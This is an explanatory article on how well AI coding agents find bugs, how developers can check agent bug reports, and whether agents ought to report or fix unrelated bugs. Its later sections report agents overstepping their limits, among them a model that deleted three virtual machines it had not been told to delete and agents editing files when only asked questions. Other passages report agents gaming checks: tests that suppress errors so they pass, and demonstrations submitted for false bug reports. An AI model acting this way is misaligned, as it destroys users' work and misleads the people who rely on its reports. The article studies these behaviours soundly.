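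A program has a finite number of bugs. If it has U bugs and the combined runs produce K distinct findings, with K larger than U, then the fraction of false findings is at least 1 − U/K. For example, 2,500 distinct findings about a program with 1,000 bugs would include at least 1,500 false ones. Five or ten runs can't prove that a model would keep producing new findings forever, but Luna showed no sign of running out. Its last five runs raised the number of distinct findings from 5,689 to 7,472.

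Other experiments also found that repeated readings catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one reading caught 10.7% of 110 faulty pieces of code. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct code. Twenty readings from three families of models caught 48.2% of the faulty code and flagged 36.0% of the correct code.

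Findings that no other source confirms tend to vary the most between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models' findings with a list of vulnerabilities from Snyk's own scanner. Of the listed vulnerabilities that models found, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the findings that weren't on the list. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical security scans produced 243 distinct findings, but only 56 appeared every time. A finding that appears in only some runs may be a false alarm or a real bug that is hard to spot, and how often it appears isn't enough to tell which.

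When a developer asks for a spreadsheet option, the agent normally runs once. Even if the agent can notice the old bug, whether it does so in that run may depend on chance.

### What more reasoning buys

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In Paina and colleagues' tests, raising it increased recall and hardly changed precision. Luna's recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest setting to 17.3% at the highest, while the cost of auditing all 20 projects rose from $8 to $131. Sol's recall rose from 11.4% to 20.8%, and its cost rose from $276 to $1,185.

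With more reasoning, the models' recall rose mostly because they reported more findings. Luna submitted 2,027 findings at the lowest reasoning setting and 6,636 at the highest, while its precision stayed between 6.5% and 7.1%. Across models and settings, the number of findings had a 0.94 correlation with recall. More reasoning evidently helped the models find additional bugs, but it didn't make them better at choosing bugs that maintainers would fix.

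A cheaper model that reasons longer can beat a more expensive one. Luna at its highest effort setting had better recall and precision than Sol at medium effort, for less than a fifth of the cost. A newer or larger model doesn't always find more bugs, either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, replacing the model with a stronger one from the same company reduced the recall of eight readings by 26.4 percentage points.

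The effect of reasoning effort is harder to predict when the agent is doing unrelated work. An agent adding a feature may spend the extra reasoning on the feature rather than on the old code.

### What the projects and the list leave out

Paina and colleagues used only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. These languages normally prevent a program from writing past the end of a buffer, so the benchmark has no bugs like the one in the Linux file server. It also excludes projects above 200,000 lines, where choosing what to read may be even harder.

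The average depends heavily on which projects the researchers chose. Mean recall ranged from about 3% on sqlglot, which interprets database queries, to over 40% on liquidjs, which fills in templates for web pages. sqlglot accounted for 512 of the 2,457 bugs, and without it Sol's best recall would have been about 24% instead of 20.8%.

Some entries on the list are wrong. An AI agent that reviewed all of them rejected 8.5%, and a researcher who checked a sample of 100 rejected 12. Only six entries in that sample were rejected by both, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell which entries were wrong and kept the whole list. Even if 12% of the list is wrong and Sol's best run matched none of the wrong entries, its true recall would be only about 24%.

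The models' training data might also have included some of the repairs, since all the published cut-off dates fall within the eighteen months. A model that had memorized repairs should do better on early ones, which are more likely to be in its data. The researchers found no reliable sign of this. The test can't rule out memorization for three models without published cut-off dates, because their data may include repairs from the entire period.

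### Reading code and running it

For the audits in PROBE, Paina and colleagues told the agents to spend their time reasoning about the code instead of building tests, but allowed short scripts to check an idea. The agents may therefore have missed some bugs that appear only when a program runs.

The kinds of bug the agents missed support this to some extent. About 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appear only in a particular environment, such as a certain operating system, compared with 4.7% of the bugs the agents found. Another 3.8% show up only when a person inspects the output or uses the program, compared with 0.7% for the agents. Bugs that depend on timing or heavy load make up 6.8% of the maintainers' bugs and 4.6% of the agents'. But these three groups make up only about a fifth of the maintainers' bugs, so they can't explain why even the best run missed four-fifths of the list.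 Most of the missed bugs need only a particular input, which an agent could in principle work out by reading the code.

Researchers have begun to test agents that can use the running program. *SWEeper-Bench* has 200 tasks in which the agent can explore both the code and a working web application. Each task contains a bug that appears only after a user performs a series of actions. *GBQA* (2026) applies a similar idea to games. Models remained poor at finding bugs there, especially ones that appear after many steps or depend on what happened earlier, so being able to run a program is evidently not enough if the agent doesn't know what to try.

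An unrelated task can supply that missing direction. The clinic's agent has a reason to export real appointments and count them, because it needs to know whether its spreadsheet is complete. It could do better than an agent that only reads code at finding bugs in the code its task makes it run. None of these benchmarks compares the two kinds of agent on the same bugs, so the audit figures are a plausible upper limit for bugs in code that an agent only reads, and a less certain one for bugs in code that it has to run.

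## How to check that a reported bug is real

The developer at the clinic hadn't planned to spend time on the text export, so they need a quick way to check whether the agent's warning about it is true. Most findings in PROBE appeared to be valid, but a human grader still rejected some.

The table lists six kinds of evidence for a bug, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
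|---|---|---|
| A plausible explanation | The code could contain the bug | The explanation may depend on a false assumption |
| Agreement by a second model | Another reader reached the same conclusion | Both models may make the same assumption |
| A reproducing test | The code gives a particular result | The test may expect the wrong result |
| A failure through the public interface | A user can get that result | The program's makers may have intended it |
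| A maintainer's confirmation | Someone responsible for the code considers the result wrong | The maintainer may have judged in a hurry |
| A proof against a written specification | The code breaks a precisely stated rule | The rule may be wrong or incomplete |

The order is only approximate at the bottom, because a maintainer can say what the code is supposed to do, while a proof can establish whether the code meets a written specification.

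### Why rare bugs produce many false reports

False reports can outnumber true ones even when a model is rarely wrong about any single function. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of the 200 functions in the clinic's program are faulty. If the model flags half of the faulty functions and 2% of the other 196, it makes 2 true reports and about 4 false ones, so only about a third of its reports are true.

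Suppose the developer then asks for a test of each reported bug, and 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones remain afterward. On average, that leaves 1.6 true reports and 0.4 false ones, so about 80% of the remaining reports are true.

The same calculation is simpler with odds, the number of true reports for each false one:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of true reports that survive ÷ share of false reports that survive)

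Before the check, the odds that a report is true are 2 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.51. Because 80% of true reports survive the check but only 10% of false ones do, the odds are multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. That leaves about 4.1 true reports for each false one. If 80% of the false reports also survived, the odds would be multiplied by 1, and the developer would learn nothing from the check.

Some reports that fail the check describe real bugs. In this example, the check discards 0.4 true reports and about 3.5 false ones, so about one in ten discarded reports is true.

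### Explanations and second opinions

An explanation can describe the code accurately and still be wrong about the bug. *AnyPoC*, a paper on a system for checking bug reports, gives an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A report said that Wasmtime might copy zero bytes from an address that refers to nothing, and that Rust doesn't allow this. Wasmtime did contain such a call, so a developer who checked only the quoted line would have found it as described. But the checking agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.

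A second model reviewing a bug report may accept the same false assumption as the first. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes running more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents agreed that it contained a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions and observing how the program responds. All ten agents assigned to review this finding endorsed it. A new session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys gave identical results, so an attacker would learn nothing from them.

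The agents had assumed that whenever a decrypted message was correctly formatted, OpenSSL had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an attacker's altered versions can also look correctly formatted and produce a wrong key. A later check then fails just as it does for a badly formatted message.

Agents can also unanimously reject a bug that is real. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they dismissed an overflow on the grounds that an attacker would need at least 174 MB of data to trigger it. Another agent, which Agarwal had given a different task, found a way to trigger it with 4.8 KB. The bug is now in the public list of known vulnerabilities.

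A second model may make the same mistake as the first because both learned from similar data. Agarwal cites research in which language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Checking with a model from another company can help. In Agarwal's work, one such model found mistakes in 3 of 19 repairs that the original family of models had approved. It also helps to hide the first model's reasoning from the reviewer. Three agents misread the byte order in the same specification, and a reviewer that hadn't seen their reasoning corrected them.

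Agarwal also told some agents to refute each suspected bug instead of assessing it neutrally. The whole process eliminated about 79% of 171 candidates, but Agarwal didn't measure how many of those were real bugs. One person ran the campaign and changed the method along the way, and nobody has replicated it. The OpenSSL case is still convincing, because a test contradicted the agents' shared conclusion.

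### What a failing test shows

A test that reproduces the bug lets the developer see what the code does without relying on anyone's description. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) classify tests by their results on a faulty version of a program and a correct one.

| Faulty version | Correct version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
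| Fails | Passes | The test reveals the fault |
| Passes | Fails | The test treats the fault as correct |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't detect the fault |
| Fails | Fails | The test itself is unusable |

The developer can't apply this table directly to an unconfirmed report, because they don't yet know whether the current code or the model's proposed repair is correct. If the model has misread the purpose of the code, its test will fail on the current code and pass after the proposed repair, just as it would for a real bug.

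At the clinic, a test that requires all 250 entries would do this even if another program already delivers the last batch. In that case, the repair would break a working arrangement. The tests that models wrote for their own repairs in Active-SWE have the same weakness.

When a model writes a test, it is more likely to get the expected result wrong than the input. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had written from descriptions of programming tasks. In most of the collections it used, the expected result was wrong in roughly 80–90% of the incorrect tests. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes overall, but they still have to work out what the program should do.

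A model can also make the opposite mistake and assume that whatever the code does is correct. Charoosaei and colleagues inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. They had a model write tests for the changed code without showing it the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault.

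The model had up to six turns to revise each test so that it passed on the faulty code, which partly explains this result, but existing test-writing tools work in a similar way. After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the tests that had passed only on the faulty code still did so.

A developer might dismiss a real bug because an existing test seems to show that the behaviour is deliberate. If a model wrote that test by looking at the code, the test is poor evidence of what anyone intended. For example, a generated test at the clinic could check that exporting 250 appointments produces 200 entries.

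The remedy in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) is to keep the test's input but have the model work out the expected result from a written description of the task. The clinic's developer could ask a new session what the export should contain for 250 appointments, without showing it the loop. This works only if the description covers the case.

### An agent that infers rules and tests them

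Anthropic researchers and their collaborators (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025, *Agentic Property-Based Testing*) tested an agent that has to infer the rules it checks. They built it as a set of written instructions for Claude Code. The agent looks for properties, which are rules that should hold for every valid input. One common property is the round trip, in which encoding data and then decoding it should return the original.

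The agent works in six steps:

1. It determines whether its target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. It reads the source code, the documentation and other code that uses the target.
3. It proposes properties based on what it has read.
4. It turns the most promising properties into tests for Hypothesis, a Python library that generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks the rule.
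5. It runs the tests and reviews the results.
6. If it is convinced that it has found a bug, it writes a report with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a repair.

The instructions allow the agent to test only properties that the code is meant to have, as shown, for example, by its documentation or the way other code uses it. The agent may not test rules that it merely believes are true.

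When a test fails, the agent checks whether the same input fails every time, whether the input is realistic, and whether the code was ever meant to guarantee the property being tested. If the rest of the program always rejects that input before it reaches the tested code, the failure is a false alarm and the agent rewrites the test. The agent also reviews tests that pass, since a test may pass because it checks nothing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a run in which the agent noticed that its passing test suppressed errors. When the agent removed the code that suppressed them, the test failed and exposed a bug.

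One bug the agent found resembles the clinic's lost appointments. A library of tools for Amazon's cloud service had a function that split a table of names and values into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks would restore the original table. The joined chunks didn't match the original because the function kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers accepted a fix.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports for about $5,474. Opus 4.1 scored the reports, and two researchers judged a random sample of 50 from the top 80% by score. They considered 56% of the sample valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports in the top 80% could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

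Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, assuming that 56% of all the reports are valid. But the 56% comes from a sample that excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40.

The two human judges also disagreed often before they discussed their verdicts. Their kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 56% therefore depends partly on how they resolved borderline cases. After this review, the researchers wrote a better scoring guide and had Opus 4.1 apply it to every report. Of the 21 reports that got full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

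The agent's report on python-dateutil, a library for working with dates, shows how a sensible rule can be wrong for a particular program. The agent expected every Easter date to fall on a Sunday. For the year 2480, the library's Julian method gave 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's calendar. The agent also reported that the Orthodox method's date, 5 May, was too late for Easter.

The two answers are the same day in different calendars. The Julian and Gregorian calendars will be 16 days apart in 2480, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, a Sunday. Python had read the Julian date as a Gregorian one. The maintainers said the behaviour was intended, though they agreed it was confusing.

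The test printed in that report couldn't have caught a bug because it suppressed every error, including its own failures, and would have passed whatever dates the library returned. A separate script in the report displayed the supposedly wrong dates, which made the claim look well supported. A developer who ran the test would have seen immediately that it passed despite the reported bug.

### A real bug with the wrong repair

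The agent found a real bug in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, but was wrong about how to fix it. The function numpy.random.wald draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive values. When the agent tested it with means of 100 million or more, the function sometimes returned negative numbers.

In its report, the agent suggested several remedies, including a more stable calculation, but the code it offered replaced any negative number with zero. Maaz and colleagues say this fix is incorrect. They traced the error to catastrophic cancellation, a loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In Python's usual format for decimals, for example, adding 1 to 10 quadrillion still gives 10 quadrillion, so subtracting 10 quadrillion from the result gives 0 instead of 1.

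The researchers rewrote the calculation to avoid this loss, and NumPy's maintainers merged the change. In the maintainers' comparison, the change reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The agent's code would have removed the negative numbers, but other small values could still have been inaccurate.

The agent's test wouldn't have revealed the problem with its repair. The test required every number to be at least zero, so a function that turned negative numbers into zeros would have passed, even though zero isn't valid in this distribution either. A test that passes after a repair shows only that the tested symptom is gone. To check the repair, the developer also needs to understand the cause and test other values that it could affect.

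### How often agents can build a test

If an agent can't produce a reproducing test, the reported bug may still be real. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents could expose known bugs. They inserted bugs of ten types into six Java projects and kept those that an existing test could reveal. For each bug, they then removed the contents of that test and asked an agent to write a new one.

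The agent received a description of the bug type and the bug's location, and had up to three attempts. It could add or edit tests but not change the program. In half the trials, it also received a list of the functions the original test had run.

On 900 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 68.9% of the time, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 59.4%, and the weakest of the six agents 18.2%. Giving agents the list of functions raised success by 2 to 5 percentage points. An agent that knows which functions are involved still has to find the right input, put the program into the right state and recognise the wrong result.

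Bugs were harder to expose when the original test ran more functions. In a set of 400 cases with the same type of bug, Codex exposed the bug 80% of the time when the test ran up to 40 functions and 52% when it ran more than 120, even with the list. The bugs were artificial but looked realistic. When two other models were shown an inserted bug beside a historical one, they did little better than chance at picking the more realistic patch.

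These agents are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may do better. But because every case in WitnessGym contained a real bug, and the agents were told this, the results can't show how often an agent would write a convincing test for a bug that doesn't exist.

*AnyPoC* gave agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and SQLite, and asked them to demonstrate each bug or say that they couldn't. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 submitted a supposed demonstration for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex submitted one for 82 of the false reports.

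The ratio for Claude Code is 94 ÷ 92, or about 1.02. In the invented clinic example, learning that such an agent claims to have a working test would leave the chance that a report is true at about 34%, so the developer has to look at the test itself. When the researchers did so, they accepted only 43 of Claude Code's demonstrations of the true bugs.

In the *AnyPoC* system, one agent checks the report against the code and documentation before another writes and runs a test. A separate agent then reruns the test in a clean environment without seeing the test writer's reasoning. With the same Claude model, 68 of the true reports and 14 of the false ones passed these checks. These rates would raise the 34% in the clinic example to about 71%.

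The test set favoured *AnyPoC*, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected. The figure is about 65% when counting only the reports that the researchers took from public bug trackers. The version with GPT-5.2-Codex let only 4 false reports through, but it discarded 33 true ones. Both versions made most of their correct rejections before the final rerun, either through reading or after a failed attempt at a test.

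### Failures that a user could reach

A test can fail for reasons that would never affect a user. It might call an internal function with a value that the rest of the program always rejects, or run a copy of the suspicious code instead of the real program. *AnyPoC* rejected both kinds of test, as well as tests that crashed because of an unrelated error.

Agarwal describes a test that was supposed to detect a leak in wolfSSL, an encryption library, but instead detected a value that the test itself had calculated. The result looked like confirmation of the leak, so Agarwal added a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of the program being examined.

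The developer can avoid many of these problems by triggering the failure through the program's public interface, meaning the functions, commands or screens its users work with. At the clinic, this means adding 250 appointments, choosing the text export and counting the entries in the file. Directly calling the function that writes one batch would give weaker evidence, because another function might write the leftover appointments.

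Comparing running times can reveal a bug that causes no error message or wrong answer. In Firefox, *AnyPoC* found that converting certain text to a number always made the program fall back to a slower method. Its demonstration ran the same number of conversions on two pieces of text. Both gave correct results, but one took 165 milliseconds and the other took 5.

Even a failure that any user can trigger may be intended. For example, the public Easter function in python-dateutil can return a date that falls on a Friday according to Python.

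### Maintainers and proofs

When code depends on an unwritten assumption, the maintainers usually have to say what the code should do. Maaz and colleagues call them the "ultimate arbiter of truth". Their agent reported that LookupDict, part of the Requests library for Python, didn't behave like an ordinary dictionary. Its name and design suggested that it should, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

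When maintainers confirm a bug, that is strong evidence that the bug is real but weaker evidence that the tool that found it is accurate, because people often filter the reports first. *AnyPoC* led to the discovery of 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92. These came from about 2,700 initial reports, most of which were false or duplicates, so the high confirmation rate applies only to the reports left after the system and three of its researchers had filtered them.

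A rejected report can still be useful: maintainers classified the behaviour in two other *AnyPoC* reports as intended, but the reports helped them improve the documentation. A lack of response is very weak evidence of whether a bug is real, which is one reason to distrust Anthropic's figure of under 1% of findings marked incorrect. At the clinic, the developer may be the only maintainer, and the receptionist who uses the text export may be the person who knows what it should contain.

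One failing input is enough to show that code breaks a rule that should hold for every input, so developers rarely need a long proof to confirm a bug. A formal proof is more useful after the repair, when the developer wants to know that no input can still break the rule. If someone has written the requirement precisely, the proof can remove uncertainty about what the code does, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step.

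A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the clinic's specification says that every exported batch must contain exactly one hundred appointments, a proof could show that the faulty export is correct. Some proofs also apply to a simplified model of the program, as in Category Labs' work on transaction fees, and the real code may differ from that model. Specifications written in ordinary language leave more room for error, because readers have to interpret them. In Agarwal's work on the C++ language standard, several agents confirmed a reported defect that was actually a deliberate choice, explained only in a list of changes between drafts.

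### Claims that outsiders can't check

A bug report can have strong evidence that nobody outside the project can examine. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* describes NOVA, a system built by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Over two months, NOVA read the code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, all of which passed its own checks.

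Unit 42 hasn't named any of the affected projects, published any vulnerability identifiers or said when it told the maintainers. Outsiders therefore can't run the tests, ask the maintainers or look for duplicates.

Unit 42 compared the findings with public records and found 85 matches. Most appeared there two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which suggests that the system can find real vulnerabilities early. But the matches are only 0.6% of the findings, and because someone else also noticed them, they may be easier to find or confirm than the other 14,005.

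The total of 14,090 is also higher than the number of separate mistakes, because it includes 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a vulnerability in a package it depends on, and many applications can share one faulty package. Unit 42 says NOVA triggered the vulnerability from the application itself in 2,776 of these cases. This would be good evidence if outsiders could see it, because it would show that the fault is reachable in the finished program.

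Unit 42 has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched vulnerabilities secret. It could still publish how many reports maintainers have confirmed and rejected, or let independent experts examine a random sample in confidence. Until it does something like this, the number of bugs it claims is not a reliable estimate of the number of real bugs.

### A short routine for an unexpected report

Before Maaz and colleagues reported bugs to maintainers, they had three experts review the most important ones, with an average of an hour of review per bug. A developer who has only fifteen minutes for an unexpected warning can use a cheaper routine:

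1. Ask the agent for one specific input, the result that the program gives and the result that it should give. "Exporting 250 appointments writes only 200" is easy to check, but "this loop looks unsafe" isn't.

2. Find out why the expected result is right before reading the test. Look at the documentation, the code that uses the result and the history of changes, or ask someone who relies on the feature. The clinic's developer should ask whether another program delivers the last batch.

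3. Give the claim to a new session without the first agent's reasoning, and ask it to find an objection. Its agreement adds little, but it may point out something concrete, such as an earlier check that makes the input impossible.

4. Ask for a short test that uses the program as a real user would. Read the test, then run it on a clean copy of the code from before the agent's changes, to confirm that the bug is an old one.

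5. Check that the test fails for the reason given in the report, and then try an input that should work. At the clinic, an export of 200 appointments should contain 200 entries. If the test rejects this too, the test may be wrong.

6. Stop when the time runs out, and record the bug as confirmed, contradicted or unresolved. If the agent couldn't build a test, the bug is unresolved unless some other evidence contradicts it. The proposed repair needs a separate check, even if the bug is real.

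## Whether to report, fix or leave the bug

An agent that notices an old bug can say nothing, mention it in its final message, stop and ask, fix it in a separate change, or fix it as part of its current work. The best choice often depends on facts the agent can't see, such as which other programs rely on the faulty behaviour.

Suppose the clinic's developer asks an agent to print a due date on invoices. The function that produces the invoices calculates a 20% tax on each item and rounds it down to the cent, but the clinic's accountant expects it to be rounded to the nearest cent. The tax on a $19.99 item is $3.998, so the invoice should show $4.00 in tax but shows $3.99. An invoice for three such items comes to $71.94 instead of $71.97.

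The clinic's accounting program, which another company maintains, relies on this error. It recalculates every total and rejects any invoice that differs by even a cent, so years ago its programmers made it round down to match. If the agent corrects the rounding, the accounting program will reject the corrected invoices. The agent couldn't learn this from the clinic's own code.

### Silence or a short report

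Saying nothing saves the developer time and is right for some bugs. A developer gains little from hearing about a fault in unused code, or about a suspicion the agent can't support with an example. But a developer who never hears about the rounding can't decide what to do about it, and the error may stay in the code for years, as Paina and colleagues expect of most real bugs that agents report.

A report at the end of the work needs only a few lines. The agent could write: "Separately, the tax on each item rounds down. Three items at $19.99 show $11.97 in tax instead of $12.00. I haven't changed this, because other programs may rely on the current totals." The developer can check the figures with a calculator, and the last sentence may remind someone at the clinic about the accounting program.

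Anthropic favours reporting the bug, since under Claude's constitution the model should mention other bugs but doesn't have to fix them. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own affairs. Ignoring the rounding would arguably be taking the request too literally, and fixing it without asking would be making a decision that belongs to the clinic.

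OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex, which Tech Dev Notes reproduces, are stricter about repairs. The model must not try to fix unrelated bugs, but it may mention them in its final message, which Zed also allows its agent to do. That message has to be short. OpenAI asks for no more than ten lines by default, and for two to five sentences or up to three bullet points after a small change to one file. The model may write more when it judges that the user needs the detail, but if it has to describe its own work in five sentences, it could easily leave out the rounding.

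The developer can also overlook the report. If the due date works, they may close the session without reading the last paragraph. Unless someone copies the bug into the project's issue tracker, the report may be lost when the session ends.

### Stopping to ask

It makes sense for the agent to stop and ask when the answer would change its work. The due date has nothing to do with tax, so the agent can finish it and mention the rounding error afterwards. If the developer had asked for a discount instead, the agent would have to write new code that rounds, and it would need to know whether to match the old totals. It is also worth interrupting the developer when a bug is doing serious damage, such as deleting records every night. The rounding error can wait, because if the clinic sends 10,000 invoices like this one each year, another week costs it about $6.

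If the developer has left the agent to work alone, asking a question also stops the work until they return. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI, in the system card for GPT-5.6 (its published safety report on the model), treats needless requests for permission as a way of avoiding the task. It includes them among the faults in a test of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning.

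Agents that ask before continuing seem to overstep less often. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on ordinary tasks that included an opportunity to do too much. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held the only copy of some login details. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products did so in 5.4–27.7%.

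But the harness doesn't always prevent overstepping. In *SNARE* (2026), which also tested agents on harmless requests, OpenHands with the GLM-5 model overstepped in 57.2% of cases, the highest rate of any combination of harness and model. Both studies used scenarios designed to draw out this behaviour, so the rates will differ in everyday work.

### Fixing the bug

The argument for fixing the bug immediately is that the agent has already read the function and understood the error, and can test a correction within minutes. Anyone who returns to the bug months later has to start again, and perhaps nobody will return to it. The argument is strongest for a bug whose effects nobody could want, such as a crash on an empty invoice. It is weaker for the rounding error, because people and programs can adapt to a slightly wrong number.

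Suppose the agent includes the repair in the due-date change. The reviewer expects a new line of text on the invoice and may not notice that the totals have changed too. When the accounting program rejects the next day's invoices, the quickest remedy is to reverse the whole change, which also removes the due date. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that larger changes generally take longer to review and are more likely to contain defects.

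A reasonable worry can also lead to a harmful edit. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent that had to add a header-row option to the code that writes one kind of table in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Working alone, the agent solved the task with a 24-line patch. In another run, a second model acting as a reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. In response, the agent removed an existing setting and added a new reading function. The task required neither change, and the patch failed the hidden tests. This is only one case, but an edit based on a suspicion about rounding could break the clinic's accounts in the same way.

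If the repair is a separate change, the developer can accept the due date today, ask about the accounting program, and then merge or reject the new rounding. If the repair causes trouble, they can reverse it without losing anything else. But somebody still has to review it, and the agent may not be allowed to prepare it. OpenAI tells GPT-5.1 in Codex not to commit changes or create new branches, which are parallel versions of the code, unless the user asks. The repair could also be wrong even if the report is right, as happened with NumPy's negative random numbers.

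Both kinds of repair go beyond what the developer authorised. A developer who asks for a due date hasn't given the agent permission to change what patients pay. The agent can get most of the benefit of a separate repair by offering to make one and waiting for an answer.

### How often agents go beyond the request

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 did. It had both models continue recorded coding sessions of its employees in a simulated environment, and a monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI says these actions were still rare, and attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to the assumption that anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited is allowed. Under that assumption, an agent is allowed to correct the rounding because the developer never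 told it not to.

During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others and cleared those without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI observed that these problems can be worse when the instructions emphasise persistence. OpenAI's own instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex tell the model to keep going until it has completely solved the problem.

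The same persistence can be useful. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a session in which Willison gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and one line of text asking it to look at the program's dependencies to help explain an unwanted scrollbar. He then left his computer. The model opened browser windows, wrote test pages, edited the program's templates to press a key automatically, and built a small web server to collect measurements. A safety restriction then transferred the session to an Opus model, which found and tested a two-line fix. The session would have cost about $12 at full price. Willison was impressed, but concluded that he needed to restrict what the agent could do. Because the model was working on the problem he had given it, the case is better evidence of how far an agent will go than of whether it repairs unrelated bugs.

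Agents sometimes edit code when the user has only asked about it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it in the role of the user. In one version, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, but Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked whether a piece of code would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed that it would, then edited three files and added another unrequested change.

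These counts include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, in each case because the agent had changed only comments or documents. Still, a developer at the clinic who asks "why does this total end in 94 cents?" may get a repair before deciding whether they want one.

Goel and colleagues measured unneeded edits in 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They removed one block of changed code at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the models' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'.

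Agents do no worse than people by this measure, but they scored 4.5 percentage points lower than people on a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved on further inputs. That check uses the developer's patch as its standard, which probably favours developers.

More worryingly, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by making it raise or hide an error on certain inputs. Some of these edits may have been improvements. Even a correct repair of the clinic's rounding would count as unneeded, because the due date works without it. None of these studies counts repairs of old bugs separately, so we don't know how often agents make them unasked or how often they get them right.

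Some unrequested additions, such as tests, are clearly useful. Goel and colleagues put small artificial bugs into the patched code and found that the agents' added tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that the tasks' own tests missed. Adding a test also can't disrupt the accounting program, because it doesn't change the invoices.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions with real users and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. The agent had gone beyond the stated scope in 10.2% of these episodes and had broken an explicit instruction in 38.3%. About 90% of the episodes took effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The percentages cover only complaints, so they don't measure how often agents overstep across all sessions. They also exclude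 edits the developer didn't notice, and a change to the rounding might go unnoticed at first.

### When a true report isn't worth the work

Even a correct report takes time to read and check. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. In *A new breed of analyzers* (autumn 2025), he described good and bad experiences with AI-assisted reports. The project had received many worthless ones, which he calls "slop". Then a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems. He had apparently found most of them with an AI tool called ZeroPath.

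The quality of the list surprised Stenberg, since curl's maintainers already run several other analysis tools and deal with every warning. The list led to about 50 fixes. The rest included some false alarms, but also many minor problems where the maintainers didn't think a fix was worth the work or didn't quite agree with the report. Maaz and colleagues likewise judged many of the valid reports in their sample not worth sending to maintainers.

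If each report takes c minutes to check and a share q of the reports leads to a fix, the maintainers spend c ÷ q minutes per fix. Stenberg and a colleague, Stefan Eissing, did most of the work on the first list in a couple of days. If that means two ten-hour days each, they spent about 12 minutes per report and 48 minutes per fix, including repairs. Further lists soon brought the total to more than 400 suspected problems. curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release, so it could handle this work better than most projects.

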